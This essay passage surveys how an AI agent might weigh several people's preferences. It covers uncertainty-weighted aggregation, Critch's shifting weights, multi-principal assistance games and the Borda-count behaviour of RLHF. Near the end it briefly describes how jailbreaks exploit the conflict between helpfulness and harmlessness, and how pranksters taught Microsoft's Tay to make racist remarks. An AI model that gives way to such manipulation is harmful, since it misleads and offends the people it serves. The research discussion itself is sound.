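Ann has to be more than 60% sure that Ben is a Zinfandel drinker before his strong preference outweighs Cara's weak one. His answer is worth most at 60%, where Ann is indifferent between the bottles.

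If Ann wants to treat Ben and Cara equally, she should put each candidate function on the common scale before she averages, and leave the average as it is. Ben then loses influence because Ann doesn't know him well, which may seem unfair, and she might try to correct this by stretching his average function until it runs from 0 to 10 again. Suppose she gives 55% to his being a Zinfandel drinker, so that his averages are 5.5 for the Zinfandel and 4.5 for the Sauvignon. Stretched, they become 10 and 0, and she buys the Zinfandel. But the expected total for the Zinfandel is 5.5, against 6.5 for the Sauvignon, so she has sacrificed Cara's known preference to little more than a guess about Ben's. Instead of stretching his average, she should ask Ben what he likes.

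If Ann uses a pointer to each principal's function, she will ask Ben what he likes, provided the call is cheap enough. If she uses Ben's average function as a fixed estimate, she won't ask, and she will buy the bottle Cara prefers every month. If Ben turns out to be a Zinfandel drinker, a year of those bottles gives Cara 24 and Ben nothing, when Zinfandel would have given him 120.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues write the same sum for any number of people, with a separate caring coefficient for each. They also offer a version inspired by John Rawls, in which the agent considers only whoever would be worst off. Uncertainty distorts this version too. If Ann buys the Sauvignon, Ben gets either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and Cara gets 2. Because Ben's average is 5, the agent treats Cara as the worst off, even though Ben is worse off half the time. Halving a person's coefficient can also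 lead the agent to pay more attention to them, because it multiplies by the coefficients before looking for the lowest number, so a smaller coefficient makes that person look worse off.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. If they don't, people might agree on a plan only because they disagree about the facts. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity.

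The standard example, due to Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, is a duel. Two gentlemen both want to fight because each is confident of winning. To put illustrative numbers on it, let winning be worth 1 to a duellist, losing −5, and staying at home 0. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

from fighting, which is better than staying at home. A go-between who respects unanimous preferences would have to arrange the duel. But exactly one of them will win, so the total will be 1 − 5 = −4 whatever happens. For both of them to be right to fight, each would need a better than five-in-six chance of winning, and they can't both have that.

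The theorem fails here because Ann evaluates gambles with a single set of probabilities. Whichever set she uses, the equally weighted sum is higher if she stops the duel, but respecting unanimous preferences requires her to hold it. More generally, Mongin proved that when people differ enough in both their tastes and their beliefs, an agent with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities can respect all their unanimous preferences only by siding completely with one of them.

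Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the agent should respect unanimity only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. They proved that her utility function is then a weighted sum of the individuals' functions and her probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. If she averages the duellists' beliefs equally, she gives each a 50% chance of winning, so she expects a loss of 2 for each and keeps them at home.

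### Giving weight to the better forecaster

The alternative is to keep respecting each person's preferences, as judged by that person's own beliefs, and give up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this requires of a machine that two parties build to act for both of them. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate it with an example about a cake.

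Suppose Ann will divide the cake between Ben and Cara. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Ben is 90% sure it will be red, and Cara is 90% sure it will be green. They have to approve Ann's plan before anyone sees the cake.

| Plan | Ben expects | Cara expects |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Ben if it is red, all to Cara if it is green | 27 | 27 |

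Both people prefer the plan that depends on the cake's colour, which amounts to a bet. An agent with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. The colour affects neither person's utility, so the agent ranks the ways of dividing the cake the same way whether it is red or green. With equal weights, the agent always cuts the cake in half.

Call a plan efficient if no other plan is better for one principal, by that principal's own beliefs, without being worse for the other by theirs. Critch proved that Ann's plan is efficient only if, after every observation, she maximises

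a · P_B(observations) · E_B[V] + b · P_C(observations) · E_C[W]

for some starting weights a and b. P_B and E_B are probabilities and expectations by Ben's beliefs, and P_C and E_C are the same by Cara's. So Ann judges what is good for Ben by Ben's beliefs, and she multiplies his weight by the probability that he gave to what she has seen. If the cake is red, the equal weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Giving Ben the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 for cutting it in half.

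To see why this works, imagine that a weighted coin toss has decided which of two worlds Ann is in, but she hasn't seen the result. In one world, Ben's beliefs describe how things work and Ann should maximise his utility function. In the other, the same is true of Cara's beliefs and utility function. Ann's best plan for this imaginary situation is also an efficient plan for the real one. Ben's weight is the probability that Ann is in his world, which she updates by Bayes' rule as she observes more. Critch remarks that someone who reasoned like this might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question, although they have only learnt whose factual predictions were better.

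*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the result into a general framework for machines that act for several people, and examines how a simple agent of this kind behaves. When the principals have the same beliefs, their weights stay constant and the rule becomes Harsanyi's.

### Is the shift fair?

A bet is fair in the sense that both sides accept it beforehand and neither expects to lose. Critch argues that principals who refuse this arrangement miss out on gains. He hopes those gains will make sharing a machine more attractive than racing to build rival ones.

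Someone who thinks that red and green are equally likely expects the bet to give Ben and Cara 15 each, less than the 20 each would get from half a cake. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total of 30 and the equal division a total of 40. The extra 7 that each principal expects therefore comes from their conflicting beliefs, as the duellists' enthusiasm does. If Ann followed Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler and averaged her principals' beliefs equally, she would cut the cake in half.

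Small differences in forecasting accuracy can also change the weights a lot. Suppose Ann acts for Ben and Cara for a year. Each day Ben gives rain a probability of 60% and Cara gives it 50%, and it rains on 60% of the days. By the end of the year, weights that started equal are more than 1,500 to 1 in Ben's favour. Cara has lost almost all her influence over everything Ann does because she was slightly worse at forecasting the weather.

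Critch's result assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. This limits how much one should worry about it, because often they would no longer disagree. If Ben is confident because he has seen the baker carry a red cake into the kitchen, Cara should become more confident too, and they have nothing left to bet on. Critch lists such exchanges of information among the problems his framework doesn't yet solve. For the same reason, the result doesn't cover disagreement about what Ben wants. He knows whether he is a Zinfandel drinker, and if Cara knew his beliefs about it, she would know too.

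Efficiency is also a weak requirement. Critch points out that a machine that serves only one of the two principals is efficient. The principals must still choose their starting weights, each can withdraw, and each may have a reason to misstate beliefs as well as tastes.

The shifting weights seem unobjectionable for a wager on a cake between two adults who know what they are agreeing to, but they are a poor default for someone who acts on other people's behalf over a long period. How much Cara's wishes should count has no obvious connection with how well she predicts the weather, and the people with the worst forecasts may just have the least access to information. Ann could let her principals bet on particular questions if they ask to, and otherwise keep their weights fixed. This would be inefficient by their own beliefs, but it would protect whichever of them is wrong.

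### Assistance games with several principals

So far, Ann's principals have only had to answer her questions. In an assistance game, she learns what they want by watching them, and a single person has no reason to mislead her. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's utilities, while each person tries to maximise only their own. Each person may therefore act in ways that mislead the robot about what they want.

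A common way to learn from demonstrations is to find behaviour whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Suppose Ann is mixing a punch and asks Ben and Cara to each mix a sample glass. Ben likes 60% orange juice and Cara likes 20%. If both are honest, Ann averages the samples and makes a punch with 40% juice. But if Ben hands her a glass of pure juice, the average is (100 + 20)/2 = 60%, which is what he wants. Once Cara notices, she will hand in a glass with no juice, and the punch ends up at 50%. Ben still does better than if both had been honest, because he had more room to exaggerate than Cara did.

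Fickinger and colleagues reproduced this in a small grid world, where two simulated people each showed a robot one path and the robot inferred from both paths what to aim for. The first person liked two kinds of square almost equally. The first did best by walking the honest path when the second liked one of the same kinds, but did better with an exaggerated path when the second liked only a third kind. A later version of the work, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a computer can quickly find the distortion that most benefits a person, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection.

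Voting theory suggests that a cleverer robot wouldn't solve the problem. A demonstration works like a vote if its only consequences come through what the robot does next. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a voting rule doesn't use chance and always gives everyone a best way to vote that doesn't depend on the others, then it either allows only two outcomes or lets one person dictate the result. In 1978 he showed that rules that use chance can meet this condition only by drawing lots among two-outcome votes and procedures in which a single person chooses from a menu. For example, Ann could draw a name and let that person mix the punch. Ben and Cara would then have no reason to exaggerate, but they would never get a compromise.

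### Making a demonstration cost something

The proposed remedy is to have people demonstrate their preferences by doing something that matters to them. Suppose Ben has to drink the glass he mixes, and minds each percentage point away from 60% juice equally. If he adds 10 points of juice to his sample, that glass is 10 points worse for him, while Ann's punch moves only 5 points towards his ideal. If he drinks one glass of each, he loses more than he gains, so he mixes an honest sample. If he drinks four glasses of punch, he gains 20 points by lying and loses only 10, so he exaggerates again.

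Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial if people get enough of their reward from their own actions. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers no larger than M. They prove that if people care more than M times as much about their own demonstration as about what the robot does, they do best by demonstrating honestly, whatever rule the robot uses. With a single action, this is because a lie lowers the reward from the demonstration by at least 1, which counts for more than M, while the robot's response is worth at most M.

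Even a small penalty for lying can make people vote honestly. Suppose three people vote among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Cara's utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the other voters picks her second choice and the other picks her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she gains 0.07 by lying. But if she also has to live once with whatever she votes for, she loses 0.1 by lying, so she votes honestly. This requirement reduces the share of possible utility functions for which lying can be worthwhile from a third to a ninth.

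Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learnt from the messages people sent it, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learnt from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That seems likely, though people also behave at work in ways that don't show what they want.

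The more an assistant does for people, the less their own demonstrations matter to them by comparison. This remedy is therefore least able to secure honesty when the assistant does nearly everything.

Honest demonstrations can still give the robot too little information. Suppose there are three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ben and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Cara. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them will demonstrate it, because each picks a favourite. Seeing the favourite is enough when the robot acts for one person, but when it acts for several, it can miss the best compromise no matter how many demonstrations it sees.

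The robot can learn more by rewarding each person only for choosing something they haven't chosen before, so they go through the options from best to worst. An option earns 1 point each time someone picks it in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third. Half the time, the robot then draws an option with probability proportional to its points. The other half, it stops early and draws one with equal probability. In this example the average total is 0.66, which is better than always taking one person's favourite but well short of 0.8. In general, the worst-case shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the number of options.

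These results are for very simple games, and more recent progress has mostly been on the case of a single person. For example, the guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved in July 2026 doesn't extend to people who compete for the assistant's help.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Companies already train chatbots on the preferences of thousands of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a single utility function to all the comparisons, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked which utility function this produces when people's preferences differ.

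The usual method assumes that everyone has the same function u and makes random mistakes. The probability of choosing answer x over answer y is then

e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)),

so people choose the better answer more reliably when the difference is larger. If 80% of the comparisons favour x, the method concludes that u(x) exceeds u(y) by the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. It reaches the same conclusion whether everyone slightly prefers x or 80% strongly prefer it and 20% strongly prefer y. Who made each comparison is part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the program never sees. The purpose of the comparison and the judge's mood can be hidden context too.

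They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose information about the grant is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and nothing to the rest, while essay tips are worth 1 to the 80% and nothing to the others. On average, the grant information is worth 2 and the tips 0.8. But the tips win 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to talk about essays. The poorer students lose influence despite stating clear preferences, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly.

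Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the pooled function ranks them by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each of the others. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers rank Zinfandel first, Sauvignon second and Muscat third, and the other 40% rank Sauvignon first, Muscat second and Zinfandel third. Sauvignon has the highest Borda count, with an average of 70% against Zinfandel's 60%, even though most customers prefer Zinfandel.

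| | Against Zinfandel | Against Sauvignon | Against Muscat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinfandel | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sauvignon | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Muscat | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The Sauvignon wins, although most customers prefer the Zinfandel, which would win if the shop didn't stock Muscat. The Zinfandel drinkers can also make it win by lying. If they all claim to prefer Muscat to Sauvignon, the Sauvignon's average falls to 40%, the Muscat's rises to 50%, and the Zinfandel wins with 60%. The lie works even if only slightly more than a third of them tell it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people who provide training data also have an incentive to lie, although a single person among thousands can rarely change much.

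If people rated each answer with a number instead of comparing pairs, a standard statistical fit would give the average utility. But the ratings would have to mean the same thing for everyone, and people could exaggerate theirs.

Work from 2025 suggests that these problems are hard to remove. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang found in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF can achieve far less average utility than the best possible, in some settings with no limit on the shortfall. A method that looks for answers that at least match any rival in head-to-head comparisons has a much better guarantee. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with k people, any method that removes the incentive to lie must in the worst case do k times worse than the best policy. Their own method uses a cautious median of people's preferences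 and removes most of the incentive under certain conditions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a program that learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single average, so an answer that people judge very differently gets a wide range. They tested it on data in which some judges had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, with no labels showing which judges had which aim. The program detected where the two aims conflicted. Many "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules, exploit this conflict by making a harmful answer look helpful. When the researchers scored each answer cautiously, by the lower part of its range, harmful answers to such prompts outscored harmless ones much less often.

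A range of scores is closer to a pointer than a single pooled function is, because it preserves uncertainty about what a person values, which the agent can then try to resolve. If the college chatbot had a wide range of scores for information about the Pell Grant, it would have a reason to ask the student whether she is worried about money before deciding what to say. Caution alone wouldn't help her, because a chatbot that used only the lower part of the range would treat the information she needs as worthless, as it is to most of the other users.
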